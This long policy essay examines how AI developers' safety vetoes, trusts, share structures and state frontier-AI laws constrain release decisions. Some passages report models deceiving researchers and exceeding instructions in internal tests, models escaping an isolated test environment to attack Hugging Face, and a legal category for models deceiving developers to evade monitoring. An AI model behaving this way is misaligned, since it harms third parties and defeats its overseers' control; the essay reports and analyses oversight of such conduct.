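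The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) within the foundation and preserves its power to halt a release. The committee's chair may not sit on the commercial board but may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The memorandum also required OpenAI to draw up a contract between the company and the foundation that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

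The memorandum has no end date, and only a written agreement between the foundation and the attorney general can terminate it. OpenAI therefore cannot cancel it alone, although a future attorney general could agree to end it. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Since only the foundation and the attorney general are parties to the memorandum, an employee who saw the company bypass the SSC would probably have to persuade the attorney general to act.

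The memorandum is vague about remedies and sets no fine or automatic consequence for a breach. The attorney general would presumably ask the court to order OpenAI to comply. He also reserved all his other legal rights, including his powers over charities. But a court order might come after the launch, when many customers already depend on the model.

OpenAI could also weaken the SSC without openly abolishing its veto. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or to give up its sole right to appoint the company's directors. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, but the memorandum sets no number of days and does not require the attorney general's consent. Removing the power to halt releases would plainly breach the agreement, but gradually narrowing what counts as a "safety and security"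 matter would be harder to challenge. As Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI has published neither its interpretation of that phrase nor the contract, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions the SSC must approve.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same conditions as California's, but the wording on board membership differs slightly. Delaware required at least two foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, to be off the commercial board within a year, and Christiano's appointment meets that condition. California requires "at least one current" director besides the chair to serve only on the foundation's board. On a strict reading, Christiano does not count, because he was not a director when the foundation signed. It would be up to California's attorney general to object, and he may well be satisfied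 with Christiano.

### Two formal requests and a cancelled launch

The clearest evidence that the SSC has used its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He added that its requests for more data before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

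This is better evidence than a clause in a memorandum, because the SSC asked for delays and got them. But Kolter described requests, not orders, and the public does not know which models they concerned, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI lost by delaying. The lack of resistance may mean that OpenAI's managers respect the SSC, or that the SSC has never asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

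A more prominent case followed on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that it had dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was an improved version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just launched. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers in internal tests, according to press reports summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). People had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, which is where these faults matter most.

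Jain is part of OpenAI's management and presented the decision as the company's own, so executives probably made it. The SSC may have asked for it in private, or the executives may have acted first because they expected the SSC to refuse. Outsiders could not tell these three cases apart. A veto is shown to work when its holder stops a launch that the chief executive wants, and it is not known whether Altman still wanted this one after seeing the results.

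The decision was probably a much smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than a long pause would have been. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and Mowshowitz records the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI also paused some training and testing when GPT-6 Astra came close to its critical threshold for cyberattacks. Both episodes suggest that OpenAI's managers will accept a delay when their own tests alarm them.

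The case does show why the SSC needs the power to halt a model that is within the company's thresholds. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds for stopping development concern what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI research, whereas the trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it behaved. If Altman had wanted to release it anyway, he might have been able to argue that it had crossed no threshold, but the SSC could still have stopped it.

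### What the holder of a veto needs

The SSC has clear authority but depends on the company for information. Kolter is entitled to whatever safety information the commercial board receives. If executives keep a problem from that board, the memorandum gives him no separate right to hear about it.

The executives may not recognise the problem. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. About 700 AI agents took part. Not For Private Gain describes the earlier warnings. On 27 June OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity with the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were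 responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

It is not known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier signs. Even if someone had, a power to halt releases would not have covered models that were still in testing. The SSC also oversees development, but without seeing the contract, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it could have ordered a halt to the tests.

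By September there was no public evidence that the foundation had any staff to help the SSC oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the commercial company "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". Any shortage of staff is partly the foundation's own choice, because the memorandum requires the company to lend it the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and lets the foundation's board settle disagreements about how much that is. But borrowed employees would be checking on colleagues and managers they would later return to, so the SSC would do better with a few technical staff hired by the foundation itself.

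Anthropic's directors have more ways to learn what management has not told them. Staff can report suspected breaches of the safety policy anonymously, and at least one recipient must be an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer must reach a board member. The board also gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. In March 2026 Anthropic published a fuller policy on reporting and retaliation, which lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. Amodei writes that the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees. None of these people can stop a launch themselves, but they can alert directors who have that power.

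Anthropic promises protection from retaliation to employees who report a breach. It makes no equivalent promise to an officer who refuses to approve a launch, though that officer is more likely to be fired. Kolter is safer, since Altman cannot dismiss him. But the memorandum names him only as the first chair after the restructuring, and the foundation's directors, most of whom also sit on the commercial board, could presumably choose another. Even a board with undisputed authority can lose a dispute with a chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, and he returned four days later.

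A veto also needs consequences for anyone who ignores it. Sharma recommends that companies specify in advance who can impose a pause, on what evidence, what must change before work resumes, and who can authorise an override. Anyone who overrides a pause should record their reasons before the release, so that a chief executive cannot launch first and explain afterwards. If managers bypass the rule, the board's committee should hear about it immediately, and those responsible should face a penalty they knew about beforehand.

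Anthropic meets part of this standard. It promises to investigate reported breaches, correct those it confirms, and notify the board promptly if one involves a material safety risk. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures. But the policy sets no penalty for an executive who releases a model without the necessary approvals. Customers could create one through their contracts, so that an executive who bypassed a safeguard would risk losing sales. Sharma suggests that businesses buying AI negotiate a right to notice when promised protections materially change and, where feasible, a right to leave.

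### Paying for a 90-day delay

The person with the power to delay a release will hesitate to use it if a delay would bankrupt the company. Sharma's 90-day test is meant to reveal this problem before the board approves a launch.

A hypothetical company expects its new model to earn $20 million a day. It has promised customers the model by a fixed date and will owe them $2 million for each day it is late. Its computing bills are the same whether or not the model is on sale. The company has $5 billion in cash, which would stay level if the model launched on time, and its lenders can demand repayment if the balance falls below $4 billion.

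A delay costs this company $22 million a day, so its spare $1 billion would last 45 days. A 90-day delay would cost $1.98 billion, $980 million more than it can spare. A safety committee could legally stop the launch for as long as it liked, but after about six weeks its members would have to choose between approving a release they thought unsafe and letting the company default on its loans.

The board can improve the position before it approves the launch:

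| Preparation | Cost per day | Cost of 90 days | Days until the spare cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $22 million | $1.98 billion | 45 |
| Arrange to rent out idle computing capacity for $8 million a day | $14 million | $1.26 billion | 71 |
| Also agree with customers that safety delays carry no penalty | $12 million | $1.08 billion | 83 |
| Also add $80 million to the spare cash | $12 million | $1.08 billion | 90 |

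Most of these measures are much easier to arrange in advance. A customer may accept a clause on safety delays while negotiating a contract, but has little reason to give up compensation once the model is late.

Sharma's test also covers the company's forecasts for investors. In this example, 90 days without the model means $1.8 billion in lost sales. If the chief executive's bonus depends on revenue, each day of delay makes the bonus less likely. The board could exclude sales lost to safety delays from the bonus target and warn investors in its forecasts that the company may hold a model back.

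Sharma presents 90 days as a stress test, not a standard for every company, because some safety problems take longer to fix. The calculation also leaves out customers who permanently switch to a competitor during the delay. Losing them could cost more than the delay itself, and a reserve would not bring them back.

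## Trusts, foundations and special shares

A safety officer or review committee has only as much power as the board of directors allows. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the board, and they usually gain when a product goes on sale early. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to give control of the board to people who do not profit from the company. At Anthropic these are the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), and at OpenAI they are the directors of a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. A chief executive who wanted to remove a safety officer for opposing a launch would then answer to directors whose seats depend on people with nothing to gain from that launch.

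### What the law permits and what it compels

Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law, so each company's directors must balance stockholders' profit, the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes the company's public benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

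Nobody can measure these three interests on one scale, so Delaware gives directors a safe harbour. A court will accept their decision if they informed themselves, had no personal interest in the outcome, and made a decision that a sensible person could approve. Under the same statute, owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a personal interest.

If Anthropic's directors held a model back for six months because of a worrying test report, at a cost of billions, a stockholder who sued them over the delay would probably lose. The directors would have the same defence against a stockholder who sued over safety if they released the model despite the report.

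Delaware's Court of Chancery applied these rules on 29 July 2026 in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the dispute in *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026). MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of cash early in 2025. Two of its lenders, which already owned about a quarter of its common stock, offered a rescue that would let them convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, far below the price in the previous funding round. Full conversion would give them 85 percent of the company. A committee of independent directors approved the deal without a stockholder vote, and other stockholders sued, complaining that the committee had not seriously looked for a better offer.

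Under the *Revlon* rule, directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the highest price. The court held that this duty does not apply to directors of a PBC, because they have to weigh other interests too. It left open whether judges should still examine such a sale more closely than usual. The stockholders lost because they could not overcome the safe harbour. They accepted that the committee was independent. Their claim that it was poorly informed concerned only the price, but the court required them to show an unreasonable failure to learn about all three interests.

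The ruling helps a board that wants to refuse a rich buyer with no interest in safety. It also shows that the legal form does little to prevent a change of control. MPower was already a public benefit corporation before the rescue, yet its directors could lawfully give two lenders the right to take it over. A new majority owner can normally elect new directors, who will decide for themselves how to balance profit against the public benefit.

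Compelling directors to put the public first is much harder. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, $2 million is about one part in 750,000, so a safety group with a rich donor could buy enough shares to sue Anthropic. It would then have to defeat the safe harbour, which would be hard if the board had minuted a serious discussion of the risks. Members of the public cannot bring such a case, because PBC directors owe no duty to someone merely for having an interest in the public benefit.

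The law therefore leaves the decision to the directors, and what matters is who chooses them.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 with five classes of stock, which separate economic rights from voting rights. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes most of the classes, and the prospectus describes the rest.

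| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
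| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only certain limited matters | No |

The Class T share lets the trustees choose four of the seven directors, and this right has no expiry date. The trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Four places were filled in late October, by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

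The trustees have no say in daily management or strategy, according to the prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They influence the company mainly through the directors they pick and the advice they give.

One of the trust's four seats is less secure than the others because its holder, the designated director, needs additional approval to be appointed, and the appointment can go to a vote of the employees. If the trustees and the founders disagreed, the trustees could be sure of choosing three directors and the founders would choose three, so the designated director would have the deciding vote.

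The founders' power comes from the Class F share, which has 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic cannot dilute that percentage by issuing more stock. Earlier shareholders had to agree to this arrangement, and The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking for their approval before the listing.

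A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the Class F vote, so any four are enough, as Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders favoured a candidate by 60 percent to 40, the founders' votes would also split 60 to 40, and the public would in effect decide the election.

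Unlike the trustees, the founders have a lot of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit, so there are roughly 17 billion shares in total. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4 percent, worth some $21 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and the seven together own about a tenth. They have each pledged to give away 80 percent of this. Once they do, they will together own about 2 percent but still cast 50.1 percent of the general votes.

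The pledge weakens the founders' financial reason to rush a launch, although each would still keep a fifth, worth about $4 billion. It doesn't affect their other reasons, such as ambition or a sincere belief that the world is safer if Anthropic stays ahead.

Founder control ends when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days. Until then, as few as two people could direct the share, because two is a majority of three founders. Afterwards the board splits into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, companies once favoured such staggered terms as a defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board in one election. The trust would keep its majority, and public investors would gain real influence over the other seats for the first time.

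### Enforcing and amending the trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust, which trustees manage for a goal rather than for particular people (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Unlike a conventional trust, it has no beneficiaries who can go to court if the trustees neglect their duties, so the trust agreement has to name the parties who can enforce it.

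The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can each sue. Other investors can sue only if they hold, alone or as a group, at least 10 percent of the votes, excluding those of the Class F share and any shares the trustees own. Sharma, who examined the agreement, adds that they must have held this stake continuously for a year and must keep it until the case ends. Somebody who started buying on the day of the listing could not sue before November 2027. If four-fifths of Anthropic's shares by value counted towards the threshold, a 10 percent stake would cost about $120 billion. Few investors could afford that, although several large funds might reach it together.

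A high threshold for lawsuits protects the trustees from investors who want to harass them. If the trustees tried to stop a profitable launch, an angry hedge fund could not easily take them to court. But the threshold also protects trustees who do too little. If they grew close to the founders and appointed whomever the chief executive suggested, they would not sue themselves, and neither the company nor the founders would have a reason to complain. The only other party able to sue would be an outside group with 10 percent, and its members would probably be pleased with the launches.

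The rules for changing the trust have moved a long way since its creation. In 2023 there were three routes:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on an amendment.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent.

The lawyers who described the trust for Harvard called the stockholders' power to change it by supermajority a kind of failsafe against the trustees. The required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful and commitment mattered more. The lawyers also wrote that Anthropic regarded the whole arrangement as a modest experiment, which is a fair reason to keep a way out. But the trust was supposed to restrain investors, and if enough of them disliked a decision, they could rewrite the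 trust.

Outsiders could not judge how serious this weakness was, because Anthropic did not publish the agreement. AI Lab Watch, a project that follows developers' safety practices, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that the company had never shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders opposed. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, called the trust opaque and noted that its terms were still undisclosed. Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus four days later.

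Public investors cannot now change the structure by themselves, because together they have at most 49.9 percent of the general votes and cannot win a general vote that the founders oppose. The founders also face a limit, since Delaware law requires the board to propose a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it, and the trust elects most of the board. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because several parties must agree.

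Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders can overrule its trust if the employees join them. On that reading, Anthropic has moved the final override from its investors to the people who run and build its models. An investor that wants higher profits, such as a pension fund, can do little against the trust, but a chief executive can overrule it if he persuades most of his co-founders and staff. The founders and staff are also the people most likely to believe that their own model is safe.

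### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic plans to launch a model in three weeks. An outside reviewer tells the trustees that the model could help a terrorist group make a biological weapon. The founders have read the same evidence and think the safeguards are good enough.

The trustees cannot order a delay. They can urge Amodei to wait, but if he refuses, they have to work through the board. They also need to hear about the problem in time. The charter in force before the listing entitled them to advance notice of certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, gives the examples of handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring most of the company's shares. An ordinary product launch would not obviously require such notice.

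If the trust's four directors agree with the trustees, they can call a meeting and vote four to three to hold the model back. But directors owe their duties to the company and have to form their own view rather than follow the trustees, so one of them may find the founders more convincing. An empty seat would be just as damaging. In early October the trust had not replaced a director who resigned in May, which left three directors on each side. The charter at the time gave the chief executive, Amodei, the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have settled the dispute in his own favour while the seat was empty.

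Trustees who lack a majority can replace one of their directors, but the new director would have to understand the evidence well enough to vote on it within days. Replacing the designated director would also require the additional approval, and the choice of successor might go to the employees, who have spent months building the model.

Once the board has voted for a delay, the founders cannot directly reverse it. Their 50.1 percent does not let them remove the trust's directors, and stockholders do not vote on individual releases. If Amodei launched anyway, the board could dismiss him. A lawsuit would probably fail because the safe harbour protects informed directors who choose caution. However, the founders' company might argue that the trustees had broken the trust agreement by interfering in strategy.

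The founders have better options than going to court. They could bring the launch forward so that the board faces a model customers already have, ask employees to help them overrule the trust, or make it known that they would resign and that hundreds of colleagues would follow. Many of those colleagues came to Anthropic because they worried about safety, so they might well side with the trustees. The trustees are in a stronger position when they can explain the danger to staff than when they have to ask for trust without showing the evidence.

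If everyone follows the rules, four determined directors can stop the launch, but whether it stays stopped depends on who is willing to keep working for them.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI was a non-profit whose board controlled a commercial subsidiary. Investors had put billions into the subsidiary but could not vote for directors. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were entitled to do this, and no shareholder or outside body could legally reverse it.

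Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, had no seat on the board. Within three days it announced that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new research team, and it let other employees know it had jobs for them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed their letter. Other investors also pressed for Altman's return. Many employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because a planned sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

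By Monday the directors risked controlling a company with almost no staff. They would still have owned the models but could not have improved or even maintained them for long, and the same researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft without a charitable board overseeing them. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

The threat to dismiss a chief executive works only if dismissal is worse for him than obeying. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday, and by Monday he had a job offer from Microsoft. The board had full legal authority to dismiss him, but using it harmed him very little and did severe damage to the board itself.

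The episode's implications for safety are less clear, because accounts of the directors' motives differ. Fortune reports that they acted partly out of concern for safety. The independent review that OpenAI later commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale found that they acted because of a breakdown in trust, not worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. If the review is right, nobody has yet seen a board of this kind try to stop a dangerous release against the chief executive's wishes. The directors also explained themselves badly, giving the staff one vague phrase and no examples. A board that could point to a specific danger might find more support.

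Even so, the board's reasons had little to do with its defeat. It lost because employees could leave, a rival employer wanted them, and the company was worth far less without them. All three conditions hold at any leading AI developer, including Anthropic. Anthropic's Class E shares may help by giving employees a formal vote on some matters, so that they can influence a dispute without threatening to resign. But if Mowshowitz is right about what that vote can do, employees revolting against the trustees would now have a lawful procedure as well as the threat of resigning.

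### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring left the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, with 26 percent of the commercial company but the power to appoint and remove all of its directors. On paper, this gives the foundation more control than Anthropic's trust has, because there is no designated director to win over and no bloc of founders' seats. OpenAI has no equivalent of the Class F share, and Altman cannot outvote the foundation at a stockholders' meeting.

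The foundation's independence is much weaker because the two boards overlap. If the commercial directors approved a reckless launch, the foundation's members would have to vote themselves off the commercial board to remove them. Anthropic's trustees do not have this problem because the company's directors are different people, so the trustees can replace them without losing their own positions.

The foundation also has a large financial stake, whereas the LTBT has none. The foundation's directors cannot keep the money, but every rise in OpenAI's value increases what they can spend on charity. If delaying a launch cut the company's value by $20 billion, the foundation would lose $5.2 billion that it might have spent on, say, medical research. A conscientious director could easily see this as a reason to approve the launch. However, a foundation with money can hire its own experts, while trustees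 with no assets depend on the company or donors for help.

The restructuring does not prevent a repeat of 2023, when OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but the threat of a mass departure defeated them. Although the attorneys general can stop OpenAI from quietly abolishing the foundation's rights, they cannot order researchers to stay.

### Insulation from investors and the power of founders

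Anthropic presents its trust as a way to give directors the right incentives when their decisions will affect people far beyond the company. Investors who own shares for a few months have little reason to care about a disaster that might happen in five years, and a board they elect will be under pressure to produce quick returns. That pressure is likely to be strong, as The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it spent billions. Under the present structure, a fund that loses patience can sell its shares but cannot replace the board.

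Anthropic's prospectus warns buyers that they will generally be unable to affect any vote, and many companies now offer similar terms. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that investors do not necessarily suffer when founders keep control. But it may only mean that founders with the most promising companies can demand the most votes, and stock returns do not measure safety.

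People who have served on the trust speak well of it. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, praised the commitment of Anthropic's leaders and trustees to safety and said it had endured as the company grew. Anthropic published his remarks in its own announcement, so they are weak evidence, but he has seen the trust from the inside and few critics have.

Sceptics dislike guardians whom nobody can hold to account. In Fortune, a critic named Fried compares OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker that had an independent board although the consumer goods company Unilever owned it. After Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, several American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. Fried complains that the board members "could do whatever they wanted" however much they hurt the parent company, and that nobody could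 easily remove them. He calls the arrangement ill-considered and says he had not expected anyone to copy it.

His complaint is that the guardians are too strong, and a supporter of AI safety might reply that this is the purpose. Unilever would not have been constrained by a board it could dismiss as soon as the board became expensive. The complaint is stronger when the guardians are wrong. Trustees with no stake in the company lose no money if they cause a foolish delay, and they may not understand the technology. Mowshowitz sees the LTBT as a body for general good governance rather than AI safety, and the backgrounds of its four members in October support his view. Kevin Frazier, the law professor who studied the prospectus, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also noted that the founders helped to choose the first trustees,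 which may have preserved the mission or compromised the trustees' independence.

Any measure that protects Anthropic from impatient investors also protects its founders from investors with a legitimate complaint. In most listed companies, large shareholders who believe that the chief executive is lying or taking wild risks can campaign to replace the board. At Anthropic, they cannot elect anyone to the board while the founders stay united. The company believes its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and public shareholders have no way to act if they come to disagree.

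This fits Seip's remark that people in politics try to bind others and not themselves. The Class F share binds future investors very tightly, while the founders gave themselves more votes than their shares would otherwise carry. Only the trust can check the founders, and it is not fully separate from them. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company and exempts it from some of its usual rules, including the one that requires an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that ordinarily finds independent directors, although the trustees do not have to follow its suggestions.

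In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust fills both of their seats, so the directors closest to the safety evidence do not depend on the founders for their positions.

Power will remain concentrated after the founders' share lapses, because five or fewer trustees will still control a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors, and public investors will have no vote in choosing them. If an outsider not committed to Anthropic's mission gained control of the Class T share, the directors would still have to balance profit against the public benefit, but almost any informed decision would satisfy the safe harbour.

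## Laws that hold developers to their frameworks

A company's trustees and founders can agree to change its structure, but they cannot amend a statute. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires large AI developers to write and publish a safety framework. The developer chooses the rules in its framework, but if it departs from them, the state's attorney general can sue for a fine.

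Suppose an operator's framework promises four weeks of outside testing before each release. If the operator launches after two weeks, it breaks state law as well as its own policy. A competitor that never promised outside testing can launch without any and still comply with the same law.

In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed an early version of this approach. Companies would write their own rules, a public agency would approve them or send them back, and courts would punish breaches of the approved version. The three states' laws also require developers to write their own rules and punish breaches, but they don't require an agency to approve the rules.

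### What the three states require

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Most of it applies from January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to commission audits begin a year later.

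All three laws cover frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must have a framework. Smaller developers of frontier models still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's text of the California law, lists ten subjects for the framework. They include the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve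 a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

None of the laws sets a minimum standard on any of these subjects. A California developer must describe how it "approaches" them. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a little stricter, because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's attorney general could therefore challenge a framework that states only generalities more easily. But a detailed framework with very high risk thresholds would satisfy both states' laws.

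Before or at each release, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. It sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
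| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Statement to the state before operating | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a statement, which consists mainly of names, addresses, owners and contact details. The requirement resembles a licence, but the agency that receives the statement does not judge whether the model is safe. The fine for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day.

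### A developer may still lower its standard

All three laws let a developer change its framework at any time, without advance notice or official approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Under this wording, the operator that promised four weeks of testing could cut the period to two weeks on 1 March, launch on 15 March and publish the new framework on 30 March. An attorney general might object that the company had to follow the old version, which was still on its website at the launch. The laws do not settle which version applied. They also do not define "material", so the company is the first to judge whether a deleted promise matters enough to announce.

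The justification offers some protection, because developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a company said it had shortened its tests because new methods were faster, but internal messages showed that it wanted to beat a rival, the attorney general could sue over the explanation. The company would avoid a suit on this ground if it openly gave competition as its reason. The law also exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

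A developer can also choose which of its promises the law covers. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The general promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026, was in the voluntary document, so SB 53 probably did not apply to it. Even if the law had applied, Anthropic would only have had to publish the new text and its reasons for the change, which it did anyway.

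The laws therefore punish a developer for breaking its current standard but do very little to stop it from adopting a lower one. They still offer some protection against the other ways of overriding a framework. If an executive quietly waives the testing rule for one launch, the company breaks the law. To avoid that, the company would have to change the rule first, which leaves a public record that a waiver might not.

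### How the state would learn of a breach

An attorney general cannot sue over a breach nobody has noticed. The states rely on incident reports, employees and, in Illinois, auditors.

The incident reports will cover less than their name suggests, because all but one category of critical safety incident requires harm. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. The one category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

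According to the public facts, nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Under these definitions, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the models had deceived it in the way the last category describes. Whether they did would be open to argument, although most people would call the episode a serious loss of control.

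Employees may be a better source. California forbids a developer to punish employees for telling the attorney general about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. If such an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The court can also make the developer pay the employee's legal fees. These rules protect a safety officer who reports a launch, but they do not expressly protect one who refuses to approve it without reporting it. Illinois also forbids retaliation, and both states let these employees report through a state hotline. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

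Only Illinois requires an outside audit. Another law firm's analysis, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes this as a move from self-reporting to verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking.

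The auditor reports on whether the company substantially complied with the framework duties and explains any material departures. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The attorney general's copy may also be redacted.

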